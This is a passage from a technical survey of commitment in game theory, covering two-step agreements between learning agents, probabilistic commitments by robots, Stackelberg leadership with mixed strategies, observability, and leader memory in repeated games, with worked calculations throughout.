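One-step commitments can't get the agents to exchange favours. In the last period, the agent whose turn it is to do a favour would lose 1 and get nothing back, so it refuses. The agent whose turn comes one period earlier expects this and refuses too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. One-step commitment doesn't change this, because the agent that receives a favour would play A2 anyway. The agent that does the favour needs a promise about the next period.

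A two-step agreement can include that promise. One agent proposes A1 followed by A2, and the other proposes A2 followed by A1. The first gains −1 + 2γ and the second gains 2 − γ, or 0.98 and 1.01 when γ is 0.99. Both gain from every such agreement, including one for the last two periods, so the agreements don't unravel backward from the final period (own calculation).

Zhu and colleagues extended their training method so that agents could propose several actions at once, and the agents learned to alternate. These agents earned far more than agents trained with three other methods. But Zhu and colleagues describe multi-step proposals only for their own method, so the gap may be due more to the longer commitments than to better training. They call the result a tit-for-tat agreement, although the agents followed a fixed schedule, and tit-for-tat usually means copying the other player's last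 move.

Agents who can't commit can also take turns if the game has no known last period. Suppose they alternate until one of them fails to do a favour, and then both play A2 forever. An agent whose turn it is to do a favour expects −1, then 2, then −1, and so on, which is worth

−1 + 2γ − γ² + 2γ³ − … = (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²).

If the agent due to do the favour plays A2 instead, it gets 0 now and 0 in every later period. Doing the favour is therefore at least as good when γ is ½ or more. The agent that receives the favour is already playing its best reply, and the threat is as credible as permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma (own calculation).

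The first agent to do a favour under a two-step agreement also needs γ to be above ½, because it gains −1 + 2γ. Two-step commitment therefore doesn't require an endless future, but the first agent must still be patient. Longer commitments can work with a less patient agent. If Column promises two favours in return for one, Row gains −1 + 2γ + 2γ², which is positive when γ is above about 0.37. If Column promises a favour in every later period, Row agrees whenever γ is above ⅓. Without a commitment, Column would stop as soon as Row had done its part (own calculation).

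### The cost of longer agreements

Zhu and colleagues note that the size of a commitment grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers. The number of possible commitments grows much faster. An agent with two actions can propose 4 different lists for two steps and 65,536 for sixteen, so two agents have more than four billion possible joint proposals for sixteen steps (own calculation).

A longer agreement also gives agents more room to free ride if they consent sincerely. Suppose two agents negotiate once for all 16 periods and start from a plan with eight favours each. Row can cut its favours to five, because Column still gains 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 and consents. Column can then cut to three, and Row to two. The cuts stop when each does two favours, because an agent that offered only one would leave the other with no gain. Each then gains 2 instead of 8. In a two-period agreement, each agent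 does only one favour, and withholding it would leave the other with no reason to consent. Eight short agreements in a row therefore preserve the full gain of 8 (own calculation, without discounting).

In this game, the best agreement is just long enough to cover a favour and its return. A single long agreement can do as well only if the agents refuse everything except full alternation, as in the cooperative equilibria described earlier. With short agreements, the agents still have to settle who receives the first favour. If both propose to receive it, they get 0 in both periods.

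### Restricting oneself before a long game

Renou found that giving up options beforehand can make a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed end efficient, which is another way around the problem of the last period. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna had already studied when finite repetition is enough without commitment. Roughly, each player needs a one-shot equilibrium that gives it more than its minmax value, so that it still has something to lose near the end. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition because its only equilibrium gives both players exactly their minmax value.

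An example with three rounds shows how commitment can help. Suppose each player gives up all its plans for the three rounds except two. The "trigger" plan cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every remaining round. The other plan always defects. With the prison payoffs used earlier, the totals are:

| | Column: trigger | Column: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: trigger** | −3, −3 | −7, −4 |
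| **Row: always defect** | −4, −7 | −6, −6 |

It is now an equilibrium for both players to use the trigger plan, because switching to permanent defection lowers a player's total from −3 to −4. In the unrestricted game, Row could have got a total of −2 by cooperating twice and defecting in the last round, but Row has given up that plan.

Row might regret this and keep only the plan that defects in the last round. Before they play, Column sees which plans Row has kept. Against Row's plan to defect in the last round, Column gets −5 from the trigger plan and at least −4 from always defecting. Column therefore always defects, and Row gets at most −7. No equilibrium of the game that follows gives Row more than −3, whichever plans it keeps (own calculation).

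Column needs its second plan because, with only the trigger plan, it would have no way to counter a player who defects in the last round. The players therefore do better by committing to a small set of plans than to a single one. They need nobody's consent, but they need a device that can hold them to plans for the entire game, including their responses to each other.

### Deciding when to stop committing

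In Renou's model, players restrict their actions only once. In *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination*, Dutta and Ishii (2016) let two players keep giving up actions until everyone who could still give up more has chosen not to. As in their earlier version, each restriction slightly lowers the player's payoff, and players can prevent themselves from making further commitments.

Dutta and Ishii proved that this leads to a unique and efficient outcome in a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which each can catch alone. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Without commitments, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares.

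Suppose that one hunter gives up hares. The other sees this and joins the stag hunt, so the first gets 4 minus the small cost, which is better than any outcome in which they hunt hares. The hunters can therefore end up hunting hares only if both give up stags at the same time. But then each could have avoided the cost by waiting, because a hunter whose partner has given up stags will hunt hares anyway. The only outcome left is that both hunt the stag, and neither has to give up anything (own calculation).

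Dutta and Ishii discuss a related result by Nava (2008), whose players restrict their joint outcomes by unanimous consent, as in a Markov commitment game. Nava proved a folk theorem for several rounds of such agreements, so extra rounds can also make many more outcomes possible. Dutta and Ishii note that their form of commitment does not lead to more efficient outcomes in every game.

### When a later chance to agree does harm

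The hunters want the same outcome. When agents' interests diverge, the prospect of a later agreement can make one of them worse off. Suppose player 1 can stop at once, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 3, or move on to this game:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 3, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. Without commitment, both players would defect and get 0, so player 1 prefers to stop and take 2. The total is 5.

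If the players can make one-step agreements, both gain by agreeing to cooperate once they reach the second game, because they get 3 and 1 instead of 0 and 0. Player 1 foresees this and moves on to the second game to get 3 instead of 2. Player 2 ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the total falls from 5 to 4. Player 2 is worse off than if agreements had been impossible, despite freely consenting to the only agreement they make (own calculation).

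Player 2 would like to announce in advance that it will refuse. But once player 1 has moved on, refusing would cost player 2 the 1 it can still get, so the announcement is as hard to believe as a promise to cooperate in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. (A leader who can revise a plan as the game unfolds often faces the same temptation.)

The players avoid this harm if they can commit only once, at the start, to a plan for the whole game. If they fail to agree, they play without commitments and player 1 stops. Player 2 then gets 3, and no plan gives it more, so it refuses any plan in which player 1 moves on. An early chance to agree doesn't help if the later chance remains, because player 1 would refuse a plan to stop, since refusing leads to a payoff of 3 (own calculation).

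Extra rounds don't cause this harm in Xiong's negotiation model, because they all take place before play begins. By contrast, player 1 here makes an irreversible move between the two chances to agree, and player 2 cannot veto it.

Dutta and Ishii's option to rule out further commitments would solve player 2's problem. If player 2 could give up the power to make agreements, player 1 would expect mutual defection and stop. Giving up C in the second game would have the same result. So a player may need a unilateral commitment to protect itself from a mutual commitment (own calculation).

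Requiring efficiency doesn't rule out this kind of harm. In the second game, stopping and mutual cooperation are both Pareto efficient, because one player prefers stopping and the other prefers mutual cooperation. *Sequential commitment games* (2017) studies games with several decision points, where players make voluntary, irreversible commitments about those points in a fixed order. With two players, some order always leads to a single efficient outcome, provided neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. This result fails for games with four players. Even with two, it doesn't guarantee that each player does at least as well as without commitment.

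The power to commit can also destroy efficiency in other settings. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, discuss Jackson and Wilkie's finding that when players simultaneously promise each other payments before they act, a game with an efficient equilibrium can end in an inefficient one. This happens because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

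### Promising actions, policies or outcomes

Committing only at the start prevents harmful later agreements, but it forces agents to decide before they know what will happen. How much this hurts them depends on whether they can promise a list of actions, a policy that responds to events, or an outcome.

Suppose each period of the game with favours has a one in four chance of a storm, during which doing a favour lowers an agent's payoff by 10 instead of 1. An agent that promises a list of actions must do its favours in any weather. It then loses 3.25 on average for each favour it does and gains 2 for each it receives, so neither agent will agree to take turns. If the agents can promise a policy of doing a favour on their turn unless there is a storm, each loses 0.75 on average on its own turn and gains 1.5 on the other's. Each then has an average net gain of 0.75 every two periods (own calculation,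 without discounting).

One-step agreements also let agents take the weather into account, because they can look at it before they consent, but these agreements can't secure a favour in return. A policy can do both, but there are far more policies than lists. For four periods with two actions, an agent can choose from 16 lists. If each action can depend on all the weather so far, it can choose from more than a billion policies (own calculation). In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents propose lists even when their commitments cover several steps.

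People often care more about what another agent achieves than about how it acts, but an agent can't guarantee results that depend partly on chance. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Singh (2015) therefore define a promise about results in terms of what the agent can control. The agent keeps its promise if it follows a policy that, when it made the promise, gave the desired outcome at least the promised probability.

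In the main example, a robot can press a switch to open a gate for a person on the other side. Each press works with probability 0.7, so a robot with time for only one press can promise a 0.7 probability of opening the gate. It keeps this promise by going to the switch and pressing it, even if the gate stays shut.

Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, state the definition formally. A commitment consists of a set of target states Φ, a deadline T and a probability p. An agent that makes it in state s₀ must follow a policy π for which

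Pr(s_T is in Φ | s₀, π) ≥ p.

The agent can choose any policy that satisfies this condition. In one example, an agent promises to be in state A at the deadline, and until then it can move between states A and B to find out which actions give the highest rewards. The policy can depend on everything the agent has observed, whereas policies in a Markov commitment game depend on the past only through the current state.

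### Bad luck and second thoughts

The formula measures the probability from the moment of the promise. If the robot has time for two presses, it can open the gate with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so it can promise 0.9. If the first press fails, its chance of success drops to 0.7, and it would make no sense to demand a new plan that reaches 0.9, because none exists. But the robot must still press again, because a policy of giving up after one failure would have had a probability of only 0.7 from the start, which would break the promise (own calculation).

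A stronger promise, meaning one with a higher probability p, leaves the agent that makes it with less expected reward and the other agent with more. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) shows that each increase in p reduces the promising agent's reward by at least as much as the previous increase of the same size, because the agent first uses the ways of raising p that sacrifice the least reward. Each increase also helps the other agent at least as much as the one before. Suppose the person gets 10 by waiting at a gate that opens, 0 by waiting at one that stays shut, and 6 by taking a detour. The person waits only if p is above 0.6, so any weaker promise is worthless to them, and above that level each additional 0.1 adds 1 to their expected reward (own calculation).

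An agent can also do better by promising less than it could deliver. In one of Durfee and Singh's experiments, the robot had time for two presses. A planning method that revised the policy as the robot learned about its rewards did best with a promise of about 0.75, while the other methods did best with about 0.9. The weaker promise left the robot more policies to switch to.

Such revisions raise the question of what an agent may do when it discovers that keeping its promise has become burdensome. Durfee and Singh argue that it may not drop a goal just because it no longer considers the goal worth pursuing, since a promise to help unless something better comes up is of little use. The agent may change its plans, but only to a policy that is consistent with its actions so far and would have met the promise from the beginning.

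An example with a perfectly reliable switch, in a place where a crowd may gather, illustrates this. Going to the switch is worth 1.01 to the robot if there is no crowd and −5.01 if there is one. Moving to safety when there is a crowd is worth −0.81. Both cases are equally likely, and the robot finds out on the way which one it faces. An open gate is worth 3 to the person.

| Promised probability | What the robot does | Robot's average | Person's average | Total |
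|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always goes to the switch | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Goes only if there is no crowd | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0 | Never goes | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The totals are this report's own calculations from the figures for the two cases. Durfee and Singh print −3 for the robot that always goes, but those figures give −2. The best promise is a probability of 0.5, even though the switch never fails. The uncertainty comes entirely from the robot's right to change its mind, and the person can plan for that uncertainty because the promise includes it. A robot that had promised certainty would have to go to the switch despite the crowd.

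### Learning that the world is different

An agent that learns only about its own rewards can always keep its promise by following its original policy. This no longer works if it learns that its actions have different effects than it thought. If the robot discovers that its switch hardly ever works but another one does, going to the original switch is pointless. Durfee and Singh describe this problem but don't resolve it. One could require the agent to change its policy in such cases, but that much freedom could let it justify almost anything. One could also require it to meet the original probability from its new position, but this may be impossible.

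Zhang and colleagues' 2017 definition avoids the problem by making promises more cautious. The agent starts with a list of ways the world might work, and its policy must reach the promised probability under every one of them. If the robot doesn't know whether each press works with probability 0.7 or 0.4, at least one of two presses works with probability 0.91 or 0.64, so it can promise at most 0.64 (own calculation). The agent can still use what it learns, as long as its policy meets the promise in every case on the list. But the promise isn't guaranteed to hold if the world works in a way that isn't on the list.

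Promises about outcomes are also harder to enforce. To enforce a list of actions, a commitment device only has to make the agent carry out the next one. To enforce a policy, the device must also observe the events that the policy responds to, such as storms. When an agent has promised a probability, the outcome alone doesn't show whether it kept the promise. A robot that keeps a promise of 0.7 can still leave the gate shut up to 30% of the time. Checking the promise directly requires access to the robot's policy and its model of the world, whereas agents in a Markov commitment game can keep both private.

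## Stackelberg commitment, where one agent leads

In a Stackelberg game, only one agent, the leader, can commit. The other, the follower, sees the commitment and chooses its best response, but cannot veto the commitment. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model to study markets with two firms, as Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues recount in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015). One firm announces how much it will sell and cannot change that amount. The other then chooses its own quantity.

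In the earlier example of two firms, the price is 2 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. Without commitments, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. If one firm leads, it does best to produce 1/2, because the follower then cuts its output to 1/4. The leader earns 0.125 and the follower 0.0625. If they had agreed to produce 1/4 each, both would have earned 0.125. The leader therefore does no better than under that agreement, and the follower earns half as much (own calculation).

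### Committing to probabilities

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains the theory with this game, in which Row leads:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row gets one unit more from U than from D, whatever Column does. Without commitment, Column therefore expects U and plays L, and both get 1. If Row commits to D, Column plays R, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. A mere promise to play D would not be credible, because Row would still gain by playing U.

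Committing to D is a pure commitment, meaning a commitment to one action. A leader does even better if it can make a mixed commitment, which fixes the probabilities of its actions. Suppose Row commits to U with probability p. Column then gets p from L and 1 − p from R, so it plays R if p is below ½. In that case Row's payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 when p is 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as p approaches ½.

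At exactly ½, Column is indifferent. If it plays R, Row gets 2.5 and Column 0.5, but if it plays L, both get 0.5. Researchers usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Otherwise Row would have no best commitment, since it could always do slightly better by moving closer to ½. With this rule, the leader's best commitment and the follower's reply form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In symbols, the leader chooses the mixture x that achieves

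max over x of [max over y in BR(x) of u_L(x, y)],

where u_L is the leader's payoff and BR(x) is the set of the follower's best replies to x. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader.

Column has to know the probabilities without knowing the result of the draw. If Row tossed a coin and committed to the result in front of Column, Column would answer U with L and D with R, and Row would get only 1.5 on average (own calculation).

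### How to find the best commitment

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a fast method for finding the best mixed commitment in 2006. It takes each of the follower's actions in turn and asks how much the leader could get if the follower chose that action willingly. For a follower action b, the leader's probabilities x(a) must solve this problem:

maximize Σ x(a) · u_L(a, b)
subject to Σ x(a) · [u_F(a, b) − u_F(a, b′)] ≥ 0 for every other follower action b′,

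where u_F is the follower's payoff, the sums run over the leader's actions a, and the probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. The constraint makes b a best reply. Because the probabilities enter only through weighted sums, this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The leader solves one program for each follower action and picks the solution that pays most.

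In Conitzer's game, Column is willing to play L if p is at least ½, and Row then does best with p = 1, for a payoff of 1. Column is willing to play R if p is at most ½, and Row then does best with p = ½, for a payoff of 2.5. Row therefore chooses p = ½.

One could instead check a grid of mixtures, but the number of mixtures grows very fast. A leader with ten actions and probabilities in steps of one percent has more than four trillion to check (own calculation). Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players.

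### What leading guarantees

A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is then a best reply, and the one that is best for the leader gives it at least the average over those actions, which is its equilibrium payoff.

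Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a stronger guarantee that also covers correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a known lottery and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. Conitzer's short proof combines the linear programs above into a single program in which the leader runs the lottery. Its constraints are those of a correlated equilibrium, except that only the follower has to be willing to obey. Dropping the leader's constraints can't lower the highest payoff the leader can reach. The guarantee is specific to two players, and *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* notes that most of the conclusions fail with three or more.

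Pure commitments come with no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to paper, while one who commits to playing each action with probability 1/3 breaks even on average. In any two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment gives the leader the same expected payoff as choosing simultaneously.

The gain from leading can be very large in other games. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) describes a game in which the leader gets ε without commitment and at least 1 − ε with it, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

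*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in games with finitely many actions and no special coincidences among the payoffs, if the best commitment is a definite action, then that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If the leader preferred a different action against that reply, it could do better by committing to play that action with a small probability, which wouldn't change what the follower does. A leader in these games can therefore beat every Nash equilibrium only by randomizing (own calculation). The result doesn't cover the two firms, which can choose any quantity. There the follower adjusts to even the smallest change, so a definite commitment is enough.

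### The same games with mutual consent

If Row and Column can instead use proposals and consent, Row can still get 2. Under subgame perfection, if they fail to agree, both play the original game's only equilibrium, so each gets 1 by refusing. The joint action (D, R) also gives Column exactly 1, so Column may accept it, though it gains nothing. Here too the result depends on a tie, and under sincere consent Column would refuse (D, R).

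Column would certainly veto the leader's best outcome, (2.5, 0.5). That outcome is a lottery, which the basic Markov commitment game doesn't let agents propose, but allowing lotteries wouldn't help Row. Only the joint actions (U, L) and (D, R) give Column as much as 1, so no lottery gives Column 1 on average and Row more than 2. Needing Column's consent therefore lowers Row's payoff by half a unit (own calculation).

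The leader in this game pushes the follower down to its minmax value of 0.5. No leader can push a follower lower, because the follower still chooses its own best reply. The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues also allows (2.5, 0.5), because Row can use a voluntary device to threaten to play the even mixture if Column refuses. Column's veto protects Column only if Row can't bind itself to such a threat (own calculation).

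In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ranking reverses. If Row commits to cooperating with probability p, Column defects anyway, and Row gets an expected payoff of −3p − 2(1 − p) = −2 − p. Row's best commitment is therefore to defect, which gives it −2 and is what it would have done without any commitment. With mutual consent, each player can get −1 (own calculation).

| Game | No commitment | One agent leads | Best agreement for the would-be leader, among equal or definite ones |
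|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer's game | 1, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |
| Two firms choosing output | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.125, 0.063 | 0.125, 0.125 (equal shares) |

Leading helps when the leader's own temptation to deviate is the only obstacle to a better outcome. In Conitzer's game, Column prefers to play R once Row commits not to play U. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted to defect, so binding only one of them doesn't produce cooperation.

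The two models also require different things of the agents. A Stackelberg leader must be able to bind itself before the follower acts, and the follower must not have bound itself already. The leader doesn't need the follower's consent, but it must know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict the reply. The follower must see the commitment and believe it. In a Markov commitment game, all agents can bind themselves, and each can veto a proposal. An agent can judge a proposal by comparing its own payoff under it with the payoff it expects without an agreement. The actions in the proposal are definite rather than given as probabilities.

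### Who gets to lead

If both agents can commit, it isn't obvious which will lead. Each of the two firms would rather lead, which earns it 0.125, than follow, which earns it 0.0625. As *Sequential commitment games* recounts, Hamilton and Slutsky, and later van Damme and Hurkens, added a preliminary stage in which players can commit simultaneously.

Suppose each firm can either commit to an output in this stage or wait and see what the other has done. If the firms don't randomize, there are three equilibrium outcomes. Either firm may lead while the other waits, or both may commit to the 1/3 they would have produced anyway. If both try to lead by committing to 1/2, the price falls to the cost of production and neither makes a profit (own calculation).

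When one of the two shops that compete on price leads, both gain a little, but the follower gains more, so each would prefer the other to go first. A player may also commit just to avoid being led. In Conitzer's game, if Column commits to L before Row acts, Row's best response is U, and Column gets 1 instead of 0.5 (own calculation).

*Sequential commitment games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz) removes the race to commit first by fixing the order in which players can commit. A mediator who doesn't know the payoffs goes through the game's decision points and, at each one, asks the player who moves there whether it wants to commit to an action. In the paper's example, the two parties in a governing coalition vote on two laws, each of which needs both parties' support. Each party badly wants one law and would slightly prefer the other to fail. Party 1 first decides whether to support the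 law that party 2 wants, and party 2 then decides whether to support the law that party 1 wants. Both get 3 if both laws pass and 1 if both fail. If only one law passes, the party that wanted it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Without commitments, both laws fail. But if party 2 commits beforehand to return party 1's support, party 1 gives its support and both laws pass. The party that votes last is in effect the leader. Both laws pass in whatever order the parties are asked to commit, but if they commit simultaneously, there is also an equilibrium in which both fail. With mixed commitments, party 2 could keep most of the gain by promising to return the support with a probability of only one third. Party 1 would then get 1 on average, the same as if both laws failed, and party 2 would get about 3.67 (own calculation).

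In another of their examples, the order matters. Player 1 moves left or right, and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes:

| | Player 2's first option | Player 2's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 moves left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1 moves right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks player 1 first, player 1 commits to moving right, because player 2 would answer a move to the left by taking 4 and leaving player 1 with 1. They end up with 2 each, although 3 each was possible. To guarantee an efficient result with two players, the mediator can ask about all the decisions that could follow a given decision before asking about that decision. Player 2 then commits first, choosing (0, 0) if player 1 moves right and (1, 4) if player 1 moves left, so player 1 moves left. This result is efficient, but player 1 gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had without commitments (own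 calculation).

Such an order does not always exist with four players, but it does exist for any number of players in games where each player in turn either ends the game or passes to the next player.

*On the Endogenous Order of Play in Sequential Games* (Barberà and Gerber, 2024) does not fix the order of play. Players add actions to those already taken, in whatever order emerges, and the game can stop early only if all of them agree. The model thus combines moving first with unanimous consent, although the players consent to stopping rather than to a plan.

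### What the follower can see

A leader's advantage from moving first depends on the follower seeing its commitment. Kyle Bagwell found in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates this advantage.

Suppose that in Conitzer's game Row irrevocably chooses U or D, and Column sees the choice but misreads it 1% of the time. If Column is certain that Row will choose D, then on seeing U it concludes that it has misread the choice, and plays R anyway. Row can then get 3 by choosing U. So Row can't be certain to choose D in equilibrium, and if neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is again (U, L).

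The advantage survives if they do randomize. Suppose Row chooses D 99% of the time. When Column sees U, it is then equally likely to have read Row's action correctly or to have misread D, so it is willing to randomize. If Column plays R about 49% of the time after seeing U, and always after seeing D, Row is indifferent between U and D. This is an equilibrium in which Row gets about 1.99 and Column 0.99, almost the same as with perfect observation (own calculation). Noise therefore adds an equilibrium selection problem, but it doesn't have to remove the leader's advantage.

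Mixed commitments raise a further difficulty because followers cannot observe probabilities directly. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower who knows that the leader has committed to a mixed strategy but must estimate its probabilities from a limited number of past actions. They prove that if the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff drops sharply when the follower changes its reply, the leader's loss does not shrink to zero as the follower observes more actions.

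In Conitzer's game, suppose Row commits to playing U with probability ½ and Column has seen 101 of Row's actions. Half the time, Column sees more U than D and plays L. Across both cases, Row gets 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it could get by committing to D. The result would be the same with a million and one observations. If Row lowers the probability of U to 0.4, however, Column sees more U than D only about 2% of the time, and Row gets about 2.36 on average (own calculation).

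Muthukumar and Sahai recommend the same remedy in general, which is for the leader to move its commitment slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent. The leader can move closer to that point as the follower observes more of its actions. In simulated games between a defender and an attacker over five targets, the gap between the leader's payoff and the ideal shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. They also proved that a leader can't gain much by misleading a follower who has seen many of its actions.

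This problem doesn't arise when the leader makes a definite commitment, because such a commitment looks the same in every observation. It also doesn't arise when the players' interests are completely opposed, because the leader has already prepared for the worst reply and the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the follower has seen only one action.

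This weakness is nevertheless typical of mixed commitments. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a best commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that gives the leader less. They proved that for payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is, with probability 1, either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. In Conitzer's game, the even mixture is unstable because L is also a best reply for Column and would lower Row's payoff by 2 units.

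Together with the result that a definite best commitment is part of a Nash equilibrium, this implies that in almost every finite game, a leader that earns more than in any Nash equilibrium does so with an unstable commitment (own calculation). The leader's payoff isn't necessarily at risk, though. Von Stengel and Zamir had shown in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that the leader usually has only one possible equilibrium payoff. Bulinski and colleagues explain that the leader can get as close to this payoff as it likes, even when the follower breaks ties against the leader.

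If Column makes small mistakes, it is dangerous for Row to play U with a probability very close to 0.5, the point where Column is indifferent between L and R. When Row plays U with probability 0.49, Column loses only 0.02 by playing L instead of R, but Row loses 2. If Row lowers the probability to 0.4, Row gives up 0.09, but Column's loss from the mistake rises tenfold, to 0.2 (own calculation).

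American security agencies have used Stackelberg models to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on flights and Coast Guard boats in ports. The agency commits to a random schedule, which an attacker may observe before choosing a target. Conitzer reports that Korzhyk and others showed that, under a mild condition, every best commitment for the defender in such a game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The condition is that if a patrol can cover a group of targets, it can also cover any part of that group. When this condition holds, the defender can use the same schedule whether or not attackers can observe it.

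### A plan for the whole game

In a game with many periods, a leader could commit at the start to a plan for every situation, or it could lead one period at a time, committing only to its current action. An example from *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) shows the difference. The follower moves first. It can end the game, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1, or pass to the leader, who then chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the leader's payoff first.

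If the leader hasn't committed, it will take the 2, so the follower ends the game. With a full plan, the leader can commit to choosing between its two options with equal probability. The follower now expects 1 from passing, which is as good as ending the game. It passes, and both get 1 on average.

Once the follower has passed, however, the leader would rather take the 2. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best at the start but the planner would later want to change it. The leader's later action determines its own payoff at that point and also influences the follower's earlier choice. By the time the leader acts, the follower has already chosen, so only the leader's payoff from that point still matters. A leader that commits one period at a time can't bind itself until after the follower has moved, so it gets 0 here (own calculation).

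One-step mutual agreements fail in this game for the same reason. An agreement covering both steps doesn't help much either if it has to name definite actions, because the follower would refuse to pass in return for 0 and the leader gains nothing from choosing (0, 2). Only a lottery could benefit both agents (own calculation).

Period-by-period leadership is easier to compute. Vasal (2020), in *Stochastic Stackelberg games*, defines a "perfect" Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the strategy must remain the leader's best choice after every history. One can then solve a separate problem for each period, working backwards from the last. In Vasal's model, where both players have private information that changes over time, this reduces the computation from doubly exponential in the number of periods to linear.

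The same shortcut fails for a full plan. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) proved that improving one period of a leader's plan by working backwards may not produce a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, even with all later payoffs correctly accounted for. Its example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a shared pot grow. Reasoning backwards, the leader ends the game at once, for payoffs of 1 and 0, although other plans would lead to 2 and 4.

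### Why the leader needs a memory

With a full plan, the leader can also punish the follower for earlier actions, provided the leader remembers them. Letchford and colleagues point out that the power to commit makes even the harshest threat credible, because the leader must carry it out.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much a leader can gain by basing its actions on past play. With γ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection gives each player −20. A leader without memory has to use the same probabilities in every round, so the follower always defects and the leader can't get more than −20. Suppose instead that the leader commits to cooperating with probability 5/9 in each round as long as the follower has always cooperated, and to defecting forever after the follower's first defection. If the follower always cooperates, it gets −3 + 2 × 5/9 ≈ −1.89 per round on average, or −18.9 in total.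 If it defects, it gets −0.89 on average in that round and −18 from all later rounds, which is also −18.9 in total. The follower is therefore willing to cooperate, and the leader gets −5.6 in total (own calculation).

| Form of commitment, γ = 0.9 | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| None, with policies that depend only on the state | −20 | −20 |
| Leader without a memory | −20 | −20 |
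| Mutual consent in every round | −10 | −10 |
| Leader with a memory, using the plan above | −5.6 | −18.9 |

The leader gains nothing by committing in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the repeated game it can do better than under mutual cooperation, at the follower's expense. The follower gains very little and would much prefer a veto over each round's actions.

Researchers disagree about whether a leader can benefit from memory. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* reports that policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues write in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games* that such policies are generally not optimal, and Dibangoye and colleagues agree. The calculation above supports the second view, since the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state and memory raises the leader's payoff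 from −20 to at least −5.6.

Memory can also matter when the players discount the future at different rates. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues found in *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* that optimal strategies may then need both memory and randomization.

### Signals at the right moment

The leader can also send the follower signals about what it will do. In a one-shot two-player game this is useless, because the leader might as well always send the signal that works out best for it. Letchford and colleagues found that signals can be essential in games that play out over time, and that their timing matters.

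In one example, the follower can stop at once, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. If it continues, it reaches a second point, where it can stop, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, or continue again. If it continues again, the leader chooses whether the follower gets 3 or 0, and gets 0 itself either way. The leader wants the follower to stop at the second point.

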